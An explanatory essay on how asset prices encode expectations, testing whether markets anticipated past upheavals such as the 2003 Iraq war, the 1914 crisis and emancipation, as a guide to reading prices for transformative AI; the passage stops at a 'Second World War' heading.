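# How well financial markets have anticipated unprecedented shifts, and what their prices say about transformative AI

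## What a market price can say about the future

Financial markets put a price today on money that arrives later. A government bond pays fixed amounts for up to thirty years, and in a few countries for fifty or a hundred. A share gives its holder part of whatever a company pays its owners for as long as the company lasts. To decide what to pay for either, investors need some view, however vague, of the world in which the money will arrive. Economists have long used prices to infer that view, and central banks routinely use them to estimate expected inflation and the odds of a stock market fall.

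The same exercise is harder for artificial intelligence. If AI were going to multiply the rate of economic growth or endanger human survival within twenty years, a thirty-year bond bought today would still have at least ten years to run when that happened, so its price might already reflect the change, as might share prices. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued from the low long-term real interest rates of 2022 that either such AI is a long way off or the bond market is badly wrong. How seriously to take this argument depends partly on whether prices moved before earlier unprecedented shifts or only after the news was out.

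A *regime shift* is a lasting change in how an economy or political order works, after which earlier averages are no longer a good guide for forecasts. An ordinary recession is not one, because growth usually returns to roughly its old rate. *Transformative AI* is AI that causes a large, lasting change in living standards, through either much faster growth or catastrophe. This definition follows *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), which considers effects on consumption and on the risk of human extinction. Chow and colleagues compare the transition with the agricultural or industrial revolution. It would be a regime shift of the largest kind, and because it could be very good or very bad, almost every price is harder to interpret.

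### From payoffs to a price

In a simple example, next year can bring only a slump or a good year, and investors think a slump has a 20 percent chance. An extra dollar is worth more to them in a slump than in a good year, because many people have lost income. The *discount factor* measures this. It is the price today of one unit of consumption in a given future state, divided by the probability of that state. It is high for states in which people are poor, so this example uses 1.50 for the slump and 0.85 for the good year.

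| | Slump | Good year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability, as investors see it | 20% | 80% |
| Discount factor | 1.50 | 0.85 |
| Price today of $1 paid only in that state | $0.30 | $0.68 |
| Payoff of a safe bond | $1 | $1 |
| Payoff of a share | $50 | $110 |
| Market-implied probability | 30.6% | 69.4% |

The third row is the product of the first two, and every other price follows from it. To value any asset, multiply its payoff in each state by the price of a dollar in that state, and add up:

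price = sum over states of (probability × discount factor × payoff)

In *Empirical Asset Pricing*, a survey of the research behind the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, Campbell (2014) writes this as P = E[MX], where P is the price, M the discount factor, X the payoff and E the probability-weighted average. The formula applies to any number of possible future states.

The bond pays a dollar either way, so it costs 0.30 + 0.68 = $0.98, and its buyer earns 2.0 percent. The share costs 0.30 × 50 + 0.68 × 110 = $89.80. On average it pays $98, so its buyers expect to earn 9.1 percent. The gap of 7.1 percentage points is a *risk premium*, the extra return investors require for holding an asset that does badly in bad times. The share is cheap because it pays least when money matters most to investors, not because they are too pessimistic about it.

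### Why the odds in a price differ from what investors believe

Someone who sees only the prices can calculate a probability of a slump from them. A dollar payable in a slump costs 30 cents and a dollar payable in any event costs 98 cents, so the probability is 0.30/0.98, or 30.6 percent. This *market-implied probability*, which finance textbooks call the risk-neutral probability, is the one that would justify the price if investors did not care about risk. It is higher than the 20 percent probability that every investor in the example believes.

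A household may pay a lot to insure against a flood it thinks very unlikely, as Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues (2015) point out in *Market-Based Probabilities*. Market-implied probabilities likewise mix likelihood with how much people value resources in each future. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, for which the paper was written, recommended them to policymakers for precisely that reason, though the paper concedes that they may not make very reliable forecasts. Kitsul and Wright (2012), in *The Economics of Options-Implied Inflation Probability Density Functions*, compared the odds of different inflation rates implied by option prices with those from statistical models. They found that option prices gave considerably more weight to both deflation and high inflation, and infer that investors especially value money in those two states. This inference assumes that the statistical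 odds are right. The same gap would appear if investors simply thought extreme inflation outcomes were more likely than the models estimated.

That ambiguity is general. If the investors in the table were instead indifferent to risk, applied a discount factor of 0.98 in both states, and believed there was a 30.6 percent chance of a slump, every price would be the same. Campbell concludes that we cannot infer investors' beliefs from prices alone, and that we also need outside evidence about either their beliefs or their attitude to risk.

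A market price also need not reflect a single belief. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of a slump at 10 percent and a pessimist puts it at 40 percent. Both can trade protection against a slump at the same 30-cent price, and each trades until they don't want to trade any more at that price. The optimist sells protection until a slump would hurt so much that their discount factor for it rises to 3.0. The pessimist buys protection until theirs falls to 0.75. "The market's belief" is shorthand for the outcome of such trades, in which people with more money and more appetite for risk have more influence.

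For transformative AI the distortion runs in both directions, because prices understate the odds of states in which people are rich and overstate the odds of states in which they are poor. If the example also includes a 20 percent chance of a boom that doubles living standards, and a dollar is worth half as much to people who are twice as rich, the discount factor is 0.49 in the boom and averages 0.98 otherwise. A contract paying $1 in the boom then costs 9.8 cents, and the price of the safe bond falls to 88.2 cents. Dividing the first price by the second gives a market-implied probability of 11 percent for the boom, although everyone believes it is 20 percent.

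Extinction is an exception. Andrews and Farboodi note that the discount factor after human extinction should be zero, since nobody would be left to spend the money, and that it might also be zero in a world so abundant that nobody lacked anything. A contract paying $1 on extinction would therefore be worthless, however likely extinction was. If investors in the original example came to fear a 10 percent chance of extinction, the price of every asset would fall by a tenth. The slump contract would fall to 27 cents and the bond to 88.2 cents, but their ratio, and so the market-implied probability of a slump, would stay at 30.6 percent. Andrews and Farboodi prove more generally that the relative price of two assets that pay on the same date carries no information about the chance that money becomes worthless by then.

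### Bonds, shares, options and event contracts

Government bonds come closest to isolating the discount factor, because their payments are fixed. A bond's yield is the yearly return to a buyer who holds it to the end, and it rises when the price falls. The yield on an ordinary bond also has to cover expected inflation, which can outweigh everything else. The US Treasury therefore sells inflation-protected securities, or *TIPS*, whose payments rise with consumer prices. The yearly return after inflation is the *real yield*, and TIPS provide a direct but imperfect measure of it for the United States. Chow and colleagues list risk premiums, thin trading and quirks in how the securities work among the sources of distortion. Data on inflation-protected bonds begin only in 1985 for Britain and 1999 for the United States, so anyone studying an earlier episode has to use ordinary bonds, whose yields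 combine the effects of growth, inflation and the risk that the government defaults.

Even a perfect real yield cannot distinguish good news from bad. In the example above, a 20 percent chance of doubled living standards and a 10 percent chance of extinction each lowered the price of the safe bond from 98 cents to 88.2 cents, raising its yield to 13.4 percent.

A share price depends on an unknown payoff as well as the unknown discount factor, and the two can move the price in opposite directions. If the share in the example pays $150 in the boom, compared with $110 in a good year, its average payoff rises from $98 to $108.40. Yet its price falls from $89.80 to $86.54, because the extra money arrives when people need it least. Only a boom payoff above about $183 would raise the price. Shares also provide information that bonds do not, because they differ from company to company. Investors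 who expect a particular technology or war can favor the firms that stand to gain, and the relative prices of those firms will move even if the market as a whole does not.

Options give the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price by a set date. By comparing options with slightly different set prices, an analyst can work out what investors would pay now to receive a dollar only if the outcome falls within a given narrow range. Repeating this for every range gives a market-implied distribution of outcomes. The Minneapolis Fed used this method to make estimates six or twelve months ahead for shares and up to five years ahead for inflation. Feldman and colleagues admit that few people trade options on extreme outcomes, so they extrapolated that part of the distribution, which is usually the part policymakers care about most.

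The simplest instrument pays $1 if a stated event occurs and nothing otherwise, like the claims in the table. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange that opened in 2021, lists thousands of these event contracts. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, found that its prices predicted the Federal Reserve's interest rate 150 days ahead about as well as professional forecasters did, and predicted headline inflation better than the consensus of economists. Such events are frequent and quickly settled, and prices are less reliable for unlikely events. Using data on more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, found that cheap contracts win far too rarely for buyers to break even, with very large losses on those that cost less than 10 cents. A 5-cent price on some upheaval is therefore poor evidence of a 5 percent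 chance, even before any correction for risk. The sums at stake are also small. Diercks and colleagues report a $7 million limit on one trader's exposure in a market, whereas private investors held some $17 trillion of Treasury debt when Chow and colleagues wrote. There is no deep market in contracts on economic growth decades ahead, and Chow and colleagues list creating one as future work.

### What market efficiency does and does not promise

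The case for trusting these prices rests on the *efficient market hypothesis*, the claim that prices reflect available information, so no one can expect to beat the market by using that information. *Eugene Fama* (Cochrane, 2013) describes how competition brings this about. Traders who see a sign of high future value try to buy, and they bid the price up until it reflects what they saw.

Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, gave the idea its standard form. He defined an efficient market as one in which prices always "fully reflect" available information, and at once remarked that this was too general to test. His testable version starts from a body of information, Φ, and a theory of the return investors require on an asset given its risk. Call the actual return minus the required return z. The market is efficient with respect to Φ if

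E(z | Φ) = 0

that is, if nothing in Φ helps anyone predict returns above the fair reward for risk. In the weak form of the hypothesis Φ holds only past prices, in the semi-strong form all public information, and in the strong form private information too. Fama called it an extreme hypothesis and did not expect it to be literally true.

Applying the equation requires a theory of what returns investors demand, and so does testing it. If the share in the example earned 7.1 points more than the bond year after year, the gap could be a missed opportunity or a fair premium, and the returns alone would not show which. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem.

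Fama's equation means that prices are hard to beat, and there is good evidence for this, since professional fund managers as a group do not outperform the market. People often move from this to the different claim that prices are accurate. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000), a survey for the Reserve Bank of Australia, does so within a few lines, going from prices that reflect all information to a market that makes no systematic errors. Chow and colleagues are more careful, writing that a price is "almost certainly wrong" and that efficiency means only that nobody knows whether it is too high or too low.

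Market prices could be far from true value without anyone noticing. *Does the Stock Market Rationally Reflect Fundamental Values?* (Summers 1986) models a stock market in which the gap between price and true value has a standard deviation of nearly 30 percent, and half of any error disappears after about three years. Errors that fade this slowly are hard to detect in returns. The correlation between one month's excess return and the next would be about −0.008, while an estimate from fifty years of data would have a standard error of 0.042. A researcher would need just over 5,000 years of data for an even chance of detecting the errors. Traders would also struggle to notice them, because even one who knew the true value and bought when prices were a full standard deviation below it could expect only an extra 0.56 percent a month, against monthly swings of about 6 percent.

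Summers invented the errors to check the statistical tests, so his calculation does not show that real prices stray so far. Campbell recounts that soon afterwards, in the late 1980s, researchers including Fama looked at longer horizons and found that share prices that are high relative to dividends tend to precede low returns over the following years. Fama attributes this to risk premiums that change over time, while Robert Shiller, who shared the Nobel prize with him, attributes it to investors' mistakes. Although they agree on the facts, anyone who wants to forecast profits from the level of the stock market has to choose between their explanations.

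Market efficiency does not guarantee that prices foresee rare breaks. The equation holds relative to Φ, the available information, so if nothing in that information points to a coming break, the price can be efficient and still not move until the day itself. If investors rightly put the chance at 5 percent, the price will include a small allowance for the event and then jump when it happens, and in hindsight investors will seem to have been taken by surprise. Much of the evidence for efficiency also comes from events that recur by the thousand, such as earnings announcements, where traders quickly find out if they misjudged them. Someone who bets on an upheaval twenty years away may wait most of that time to learn whether they were right, and the costs and risks of holding such a bet (the limits to arbitrage) can keep a wrong price from being corrected. Chow and colleagues treat efficiency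 as a reasonable starting assumption, and they also list tests of how well markets forecast over long horizons as future work.

Prices can still anticipate a historic break when their level is wrong. In Summers's hypothetical market, prices respond immediately to real news even when they are off by 30 percent, so they could move in the right direction before a war or a boom. But errors account for three-quarters of the variance of returns in that market. A rise or fall before a historic event may therefore reflect either foresight or error, and its timing alone does not show which.

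## Deciding whether a market anticipated an event

A chart on which shares fall a month before a war is weak evidence of foresight, because shares also fall in many months that no war follows. To count as *anticipation*, a price movement has to come before the event, go in the right direction, be of a size that fits the event's likely effect, and exceed what other news explains. The interval between the first clear movement and the event is the *lead time*. The test has six steps:

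1. Name the event and its date before looking at any prices. "The war" could mean the ultimatum, the invasion or the surrender.
2. Choose an asset whose value depended on the event.
3. Estimate how much the event should have changed the price, using similar past events or theory.
4. Find when the price moved, and by how much.
5. Rule out other news that could have moved it.
6. Compare the price with what informed people said at the time. If the two agree, investors may have anticipated the event, but the price told nobody anything new.

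### The Iraq war of 2003

The US-led invasion of Iraq, which began on March 20, 2003, suits the test unusually well because people were trading on the event beforehand. From September 2002, Tradesports, an Irish betting exchange, listed contracts that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein was no longer Iraq's leader by a given date. In *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?*, Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2003) treated the contract price as the probability of war and compared it with oil and share prices up to February 6, six weeks before the invasion. They circulated their findings before the war started, so hindsight can't have influenced the results.

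Their method uses the earlier pricing formula for just two states, war and peace, without the discount factor. If p is the probability of war:

price = p × (price if war) + (1 − p) × (price if no war)

If only p changes, the price changes by the change in p times the gap between the price under war and the price under peace. Dividing the price change by the change in p therefore gives that gap, which is the full effect of the war. Leigh and colleagues found that when the probability of war rose by 10 percentage points, oil rose by about $1 a barrel and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by about 1.5 percent. Dividing each by 0.10 gives a full effect of about a $10 rise in oil and a 15 percent fall in shares. On February 6 the contract implied a 75 percent chance of war, and oil cost around $35. About $7.50 of that was due to the risk of war, so oil would have cost about $27.50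 if peace had become certain and about $37.50 if war had.

Both end points are extrapolations, since the contract for June 2003 ranged only between 37 and 80 percent. The estimate for shares also depends on the method. Day-to-day changes imply that war would cut share prices by 11 percent, five-day changes imply 15 percent, and price levels imply 26 percent. Leigh and colleagues preferred the five-day figure because the contract seemed to respond to news with a short delay, which makes very short windows understate the effect.

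Political and labor unrest was disrupting exports from Venezuela that winter, which could also have pushed up oil prices. To separate this effect from that of the expected war, Leigh and colleagues controlled for the yield on bonds of Venezuela's state oil company, which rises when investors fear trouble there. The odds of war and the Venezuelan crisis together explained more than three-quarters of the variation in oil prices over the five months. The odds of war alone explained about 30 percent of the variation in the S&P 500.

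For informed opinion, they used the odds of an invasion that William Saletan, a columnist at the online magazine *Slate*, published every weekday. He told them he never looked at the stock or oil markets. His odds and the contract price had a correlation of 0.88, so traders' estimates of the chance of war moved with those of a careful newspaper reader. Oil prices also matched expert opinion. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had projected an average of $37 a barrel in 2003 for its intermediate war scenario.

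Share prices did not match economists' models, which put the cost of the war at no more than about 2 percent of GDP, far too little to justify a 15 percent fall in share values. Interest rates couldn't explain the fall either. Real yields fell as the odds of war rose, and Leigh and colleagues calculate that this alone should have raised share prices by about 15 percent. They conclude that investors mainly expected lower profits. Option prices suggest that a few very bad scenarios accounted for much of the average expected fall. The prices implied a 70 percent chance that war would cut the S&P 500 by up to 15 percent, a 20 percent chance of a 15 to 30 percent cut, and a 10 percent chance of a larger one.

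The case passes the test for anticipation. The contract stood at 80 percent in late September 2002, six months before the invasion. It fell to 37 percent in November as Iraq readmitted weapons inspectors, then climbed again. The lead time was therefore about four months measured from the November low, or at least six if the September price counts. The size of the effect is less certain. Leigh and colleagues warn that investors may have been learning about the Bush administration's foreign policy in general, in which case the 15 percent also includes the expected cost of later conflicts. The betting market was also tiny, with about $78,000 traded in the June contract over its first four and a half months. The main reason to trust its odds is that they were consistent with both Saletan's odds and the price of oil.

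### When there is no contract on the event

For most of history nobody traded a contract on the event itself, so a researcher has to guess the odds. The usual tool is an *event study*, which measures price changes in a short window around dated news. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011), in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, give the basic formula, where π is the probability that investors assigned to the event at the start of the window:

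full effect = (price after − price before) / (1 − π)

The formula shows why the day of the event can be the worst day to study. The Harvard Crimson's *Study Finds Heavy Cost of War* quotes Wolfers's estimate that share prices already reflected about 95 percent of the war's effect by mid-March 2003. That left a twentieth of the 15 percent effect, or 0.75 percent, for the invasion itself, which is too little to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading. *Stocks and War* (Elfenbein, 2011) dates the year's lowest close for US shares to March 11, nine days before the invasion. A historian who looked only at prices after the invasion would see a rising market and might think that investors had expected nothing bad.

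Even the market's reaction to the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor has to be corrected for what investors already expected. The S&P 500 fell 7.6 percent in the next two trading days, but Leigh and colleagues point out that war with Japan and Germany was already somewhat foreseeable on December 6, 1941. If investors had put its probability at 40 percent, the drop reflected only the remaining 60 percent, so the full effect of war was a fall of 7.6/0.6, or about 12.7 percent.

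Snowberg and colleagues used the 2004 US presidential election to test how much the choice of event window and the estimate of prior chances matter. Using betting odds through election night, they estimated that George W. Bush's victory over John Kerry raised share prices by 2.1 percent. They then repeated the exercise without the odds, combining nine reasonable windows with three guesses at Bush's prior chances. The 27 answers ranged from −7.5 to +12.8 percent, and only one was right. Other news during the window can distort the estimate as much as a bad guess. In the 2006 congressional elections, a conventional event study could have found that the Democrats' capture of the House lowered share prices by more than 2 percent, or raised them by more than 2 percent if the window included the resignation of Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary. Using the betting odds, Snowberg and colleagues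 found no measurable effect.

These were modern elections with minute-by-minute prices. A study of an older event, with only weekly prices and no betting odds, can establish at most the direction and rough size of a price movement.

### When a 10 percent event happens

Suppose investors don't care about risk and believe there is a 10 percent chance of an event that would cut share values by 30 percent. An index that would stand at 100 without this risk then stands at 97. If the event occurs, the index drops to 70, a fall of 28 percent, but 97 was the correct price if 10 percent was the correct probability.

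The event counts against investors' 10 percent estimate, but not by much. Suppose an analyst was 90 percent confident beforehand that the estimate was right, and thought there was a 10 percent chance that the true probability was 50 percent. The chance that the estimate was right and the event would happen was then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance that the true probability was 50 percent and the event would happen was 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. After the event, the analyst should still be 64 percent confident (0.09/0.14) that investors were right.

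Groups of events are much more informative than single events. If investors correctly give each of twenty unrelated upheavals a 10 percent chance, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will happen, so anyone looking for a dramatic failure of foresight will probably find one. On average, two will happen. Six or more would happen only about 1 percent of the time, so that would be good evidence that investors' odds were too low. But this calculation has to include all twenty events, even the ones that never happened and that few people remember.

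### Which cases end up in the record

Histories of markets mostly start from events that happened. Suppose a historian studies ten wars and finds that shares fell by at least 5 percent in the month before seven of them. To judge whether such falls predict war, the historian also has to count the months in which shares fell that much and no war followed. If there were 63, a fall of that size preceded war only one time in ten. Those 63 false alarms need not all be mistakes, because a market can be right to price in a risk that usually doesn't materialize. *Pricing Political Risks with Prediction Markets* (2004), from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that in June 2004 a contract on the capture of Osama bin Laden before that November's election implied a 27 percent chance. An event with that chance fails to happen most of the time, so the fact that he was still free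 on election day is no evidence against the price.

Hindsight also changes which events seem foreseeable. The United States made up 15 percent of the value of the world's stock markets in 1900, about level with Germany and France, and 54.5 percent in 2020 (Morningstar 2020). Investors in 1900 had three markets of similar size to choose from, even though the American rise now looks like something they should have foreseen. The sixth step of the test guards against this bias, provided the opinions come from documents written before the event and not from memoirs.

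Long price histories are subject to a related bias, survivorship. Researchers most often study markets that stayed open, and the worst upheavals closed markets. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, assembled share price indexes for 39 countries. Between 1921 and 1996, US shares rose by 4.3 percent a year after inflation, the most of any country, while the median for the others was 0.8 percent. Over 75 years, real prices would grow about 24-fold at the US rate and 1.8-fold at the median rate. Goetzmann and Jorion, in *A Century of Global Stock Markets*, an earlier version of the study, note that political upheaval, war and financial crises struck most other countries.

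A researcher who uses only American data will tend to think that investors worried too much, because the disasters they feared mostly didn't happen. How survivorship affects the overall record of foresight is less clear. Investors in the markets that closed may have seen the end coming or missed it completely, and this is hard to determine where no continuous prices survive.

### The peso problem

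Even with complete prices, investors who judge a risk soundly can look wrong until the event happens. Economists call this the *peso problem*. The Mexican government held its currency at 12.50 pesos to the dollar from 1954, yet in the early 1970s peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits, as though a devaluation were likely. For years none came, and investors appeared to be repeating the same mistake. In August 1976 the government let the peso float, and it lost more than a third of its value.

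Suppose a currency has a 10 percent chance each year of losing 40 percent of its value. Lenders then need about 4 percentage points of extra interest to break even on average. There is a 35 percent chance of ten years without a devaluation, and an economist studying only those years would find lenders collecting 4 extra points a year for a risk that never materialized. Krasker (1980), in *The ‘peso problem’ in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*, argued that a small probability of a large change in an exchange rate can invalidate the standard tests of efficiency. His example was trading in marks and pounds during the German hyperinflation.

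Almost any price that looks wrong can be defended as a peso problem, meaning that it allowed for a disaster that happened not to occur. This can't be disproved from the price alone, so the explanation deserves weight only if there is separate evidence that investors had the disaster in mind, such as option prices or newspaper reports from the time.

### Three kinds of error

When investors get an event wrong, they may have underestimated its probability or misjudged its effect or timing. The first two errors are easy to confuse because the price movement before an event depends on its probability multiplied by its effect. A 3 percent fall in shares could reflect a 10 percent chance of losing 30 percent or a 30 percent chance of losing 10 percent.

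Price movements after the event help to show whether investors misjudged its odds or its effect. If the price jumps to a new level when the news breaks and stays there, investors understood the effect, though their odds may have been too low. If it keeps drifting for months, or reverses, as the consequences become clear, they probably misjudged the effect. The recovery after the Iraq war began is only weak evidence of such a mistake. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2009), in *Using Markets to Inform Policy*, found that the war's immediate consequences were better than investors had expected, and that the industries and countries most sensitive to war news recovered. But the option prices had implied a 70 percent chance that shares would rise by up to 15 percent in the three or four months after the war began, so a recovery was the most likely outcome all along.

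Timing is the hardest to judge. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve stopped keeping short-term interest rates close to a target and let them swing widely in its fight against inflation. The one-month rate on dollar deposits in Europe averaged 15.3 percent over the next three years, compared with 7.6 percent in the mid-1970s. *Was there a "Peso Problem" in the U.S. Term Structure* (Lewis 1991) cites press reports that traders expected political pressure to force the Fed back to its old policy. The Fed did go back, but only in late 1982.

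In the meantime their forecasts were repeatedly wrong in the same direction. For example, if traders expected a rate of 15 percent under the new policy and 8 percent after a reversal, and put the chance of a reversal within the period at 20 percent, they would have forecast 13.6 percent and been 1.4 points too low each time the Fed held on. Lewis estimated the odds of a reversal from the gap between one-month and three-month rates and found them plausible. The traders would have looked wrong in early 1982, and right but early a year later. Their odds may also have been correct throughout, and the Fed may just have held out for a long time, but a single reversal in three years is too little evidence to decide.

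### Events with and without precedent

Some events are new instances of a known class. The countries of the European Monetary System, which tied their exchange rates together from 1979, changed those rates many times. Flood and Rose's *Fixes of the Forward Discount Puzzle* had enough of these realignments to measure how far the peso problem distorted its results. Investors can also learn from such a history, although they can't use it to predict the date of the next event. Meza's *The History of Mexico* records that Mexico devalued its currency in 1976 and again in 1982. In 1994 the country's foreign currency reserves fell by about two-thirds and its current account deficit reached 8 percent of GDP. The devaluation that December still surprised financial markets, according to Truman's *The Mexican Peso Crisis*.

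An event with no precedent is harder for investors to price, and the accuracy of their price is harder to assess. Investors have no past frequency to start from, and researchers have no set of similar cases in which to count how often events given a 10 percent chance happened. Most historical upheavals were only partly unprecedented. Investors in 1914 had lived through many European wars, but none on the scale of the First World War. The crisis of 2008 was a banking panic, like dozens before it, but it spread through new kinds of securities.

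The lack of precedent matters most at the third step. Leigh and colleagues could compare their $10 estimate of the effect on the oil price with the shocks of 1973, 1979 and 1990, which added $18 to $31 a barrel in 2003 dollars. Without past cases, the expected effect has to come from theory, and theories can disagree about its direction as well as its size. A price that barely moved is then evidence that the market failed to anticipate the event only if every reasonable theory implies that it should have moved more.

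## Wars, revolutions and the end of slavery

Wars are common enough for researchers to estimate what they usually cost investors. Columbia Business School describes research on more than three centuries of American and British government debt, which found that bondholders lost an average of about 14 percent in real terms over the first four years of a war. If investors expect a loss of that size, a 10-percentage-point rise in the probability of war should lower bond prices by only about 1.4 percent, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations.

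Bonds of countries under threat tend to be more revealing. For *Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market*, Federle, Greenwood and colleagues (2026) collected more than 300,000 monthly prices since 1822 for the foreign-currency bonds of over 90 countries. Military threats lowered the bond prices of the threatened states, but not those of the states making the threats.

### London in July 1914

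London was the world's largest capital market in 1914. *Political risk and the international bond market* (Ferguson 2006) uses prices and editorials from the financial press to show that political events moved London bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. Ferguson finds that the growing separation of national bond markets explains the change better than the spread of the gold standard, closer financial integration or changes in the great powers' budgets. If Austrians increasingly held Austria's debt, for instance, frightened holders would have sold it in Vienna rather than London. *Earning from History?* (Ferguson 2008) also points to abundant liquidity, as gold output rose and banks lent more relative to their reserves. If either explanation is right, the calm is weak evidence that investors had thought about a great war and judged it unlikely.

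Neither explains why the market was so slow to react in the final crisis, as Ferguson acknowledges. A Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on June 28. These are the government bond yields, in percent, that Ferguson took from *The Economist* for the following weeks:

| | June 26 | July 10 | July 17 | July 24 | July 31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
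| Austria | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.94 | 5.00 | 5.13 |
| Britain | 3.33 | 3.30 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 3.55 |
| France | 3.59 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.69 | 3.64 |
| Germany | 3.90 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.95 | 4.11 |
| Russia | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.24 |

Almost three weeks after the assassination, the yield on consols, the British government's perpetual bonds, was at its lowest point of June and July. Only Austrian bonds moved early. Their yield rose 29 basis points in the week to July 17, a price fall of about 6 percent, before Austria-Hungary sent Serbia its ultimatum on July 23. Other countries' bonds first moved clearly in the last week of July. Germany declared war on Russia on August 1 and Britain entered on August 4, so the lead time was a few days for most of the great powers and a little over two weeks for Austria.

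An earlier draft of Ferguson's study, *Political Risk and the International Bond Market* (Ferguson 2005), quotes the Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch, who predicted in 1899 that a great war would immediately cut the value of securities by 25 to 50 percent. The price of consols fell by about 1.2 percent in the week to July 24, 1914. Dividing that fall by Bloch's figures implies that investors raised the probability of war by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Bloch may have overestimated the loss on British bonds, which had fallen 9.3 percent by the end of the year in the few trades on record. Even that smaller loss implies an increase of only about 13 points, when a general war was little more than a week away.

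Investors' main mistake was therefore to misjudge the probability of war. Its likely effects were familiar. Ferguson quotes an 1885 article in *The Economist* that predicted a rush for gold, heavy government borrowing and, for Russia, bankruptcy and possibly revolution. Investors also misjudged how long the war would last. Anyone who held British government bonds throughout had lost 46 percent in real terms by 1920.

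The full fall in prices is impossible to measure because the exchanges closed. Vienna closed on July 27, London and New York closed on July 31, and London did not reopen until January. Ferguson thinks that without the closures prices could have collapsed as badly as in 1929.

It is harder to decide whether investors were unreasonable. Ferguson found no mention in the London *Times* before July 22 that the crisis might hurt markets, and on August 1 a *New York Times* headline still suggested peace was possible. Prices were thus consistent with the newspaper coverage and provided no further information. Ferguson infers that the war was unlikely beforehand and that historians have made it look inevitable. That may be so, but his argument uses investors' surprise as evidence of the true odds, so anyone who accepts it can't also cite 1914 as proof that markets underestimate risk.

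Some investors may have been more worried than London prices suggest. In *Canary in a Coal Mine*, Hanedar, Göktan and İnce (2025) concluded from falling bond prices in the years before 1914 that regional conflicts in Africa and the Balkans had led investors to begin anticipating major wars. But bonds can also fall because a country is losing territory and revenue in a war it is already fighting. In a separate study of the Istanbul stock exchange, Hanedar found that the most popular shares fell only slightly and temporarily during the Ottoman Empire's wars with Italy and the Balkan states. Even if investors did have a general fear of war well before 1914, the July yields show that hardly anyone with money in great-power bonds recognized the particular crisis that would lead to one.

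### Russian bonds and the hope of rescue

On July 24, 1914, the Russian bond in the table yielded only 0.8 percentage points more than consols. That would compensate an investor indifferent to risk for about a 0.8 percent chance of total loss each year. In February 1918 the Bolshevik government defaulted on the tsar's foreign debts.

When Russia defaulted, the revolution was almost a year old and the Bolsheviks had held power for three months. Russia's 5 percent bonds of 1906 were already trading below 45 percent of face value, according to Ferguson. Investors had therefore priced in much of the loss, though largely in response to public news.

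Prices of Russian bonds held up surprisingly well after the default. *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments* (Waldenström and Frey, 2006) cites work by Oosterlinck and Landon-Lane on Paris, where French savers had bought huge quantities of the bonds and the average yield in 1918 and 1919 was no more than 8 percent. The yield in July 1914 was 4.13 percent. A perpetual bond costs about half as much at the higher yield, so buyers were paying roughly half the prewar price for debt that the new rulers refused to honor.

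Such a price makes sense only if someone might still pay. The Bolsheviks could lose the civil war or settle with creditors, or another government could take over part of the debt. At half the prewar price, risk-neutral buyers needed at least an even chance that the bonds would return to their full prewar price, or a higher chance of a partial settlement. Ferguson puts the price at around 20 percent of face value in the 1920s, which corresponds to a one-in-five chance of full payment or a two-in-five chance of half. By the 1930s the bonds were almost worthless.

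Prices would also decline this way if investors had made a fair bet and slowly lost it, so the final price alone doesn't show that they were foolish. Still, an even chance of complete rescue looks high for 1919. If investors erred, they misjudged what would follow the default.

### Slave prices before emancipation

Slaveholders' legal ownership of people in the American South was also a claim that a change of government could cancel. Records from the New Orleans slave market show the prices buyers paid, which depended on how long they expected slavery to last. *Betting on Secession* (Calomiris and Pritchett, 2016) studies these prices, and *Comment* (Hallwood, 2017) disputes its interpretation.

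Both sides agree that prices of enslaved people of every age fell sharply between a peak in 1860 and August 1861, and that they fell faster after the Civil War began in April 1861. The fall began about five years before slavery ended throughout the United States in December 1865. Whether it counts as anticipation depends on why prices fell.

Calomiris and Pritchett tested this by comparing ages. In their model, the price a buyer would pay for an enslaved person is

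price = sum over future years i of Rᵢ × (1 − δ)ⁱ / (1 + r)ⁱ

where Rᵢ is the profit the owner expected to take from that person's labor in year i, r is the interest rate, and δ is the yearly chance of emancipation without compensation. Because the chance accumulates, it reduces distant profits most. If δ is 3 percent, profits five years away lose 14 percent of their value and profits twenty years away lose 46 percent. Owners expected most of the profit from a child's labor to come much later than the profit from an adult's, so fear of emancipation should have lowered the prices of children by a larger percentage. In fact prices fell by similar percentages at all ages. Calomiris and Pritchett concluded that buyers were not pricing in emancipation, and suggested higher taxes on slaveholding and the loss of cotton exports as possible causes.

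Hallwood objects that this assumes a risk spread evenly over decades, whereas both North and South expected a short war. Suppose buyers saw a 30 percent chance that the Confederacy would lose within a year and that emancipation would follow at once. Nearly all the profits from both enslaved children and enslaved adults lay beyond that year, so both prices would fall by almost 30 percent. Fear of an early defeat would therefore produce equal falls. Hallwood adds that buyers may have hoped for some compensation, and that they may have applied a higher interest rate to the most expensive purchases, which would also narrow the difference between ages.

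Hallwood also finds the alternative explanations weak. Direct taxes paid for only 8 percent of the Confederate war effort, and in July 1861 the Confederacy's vice president was still publicly confident that Britain and France would have to keep buying Southern cotton. Confederate bonds also sold slowly at first, which fits doubts about the new state's survival. But Hallwood concedes that only historical research into what slaveholders expected can settle the matter. The direction and timing of the fall are consistent with foresight, but nobody has shown that the expectation of emancipation caused it.

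### The Second World War

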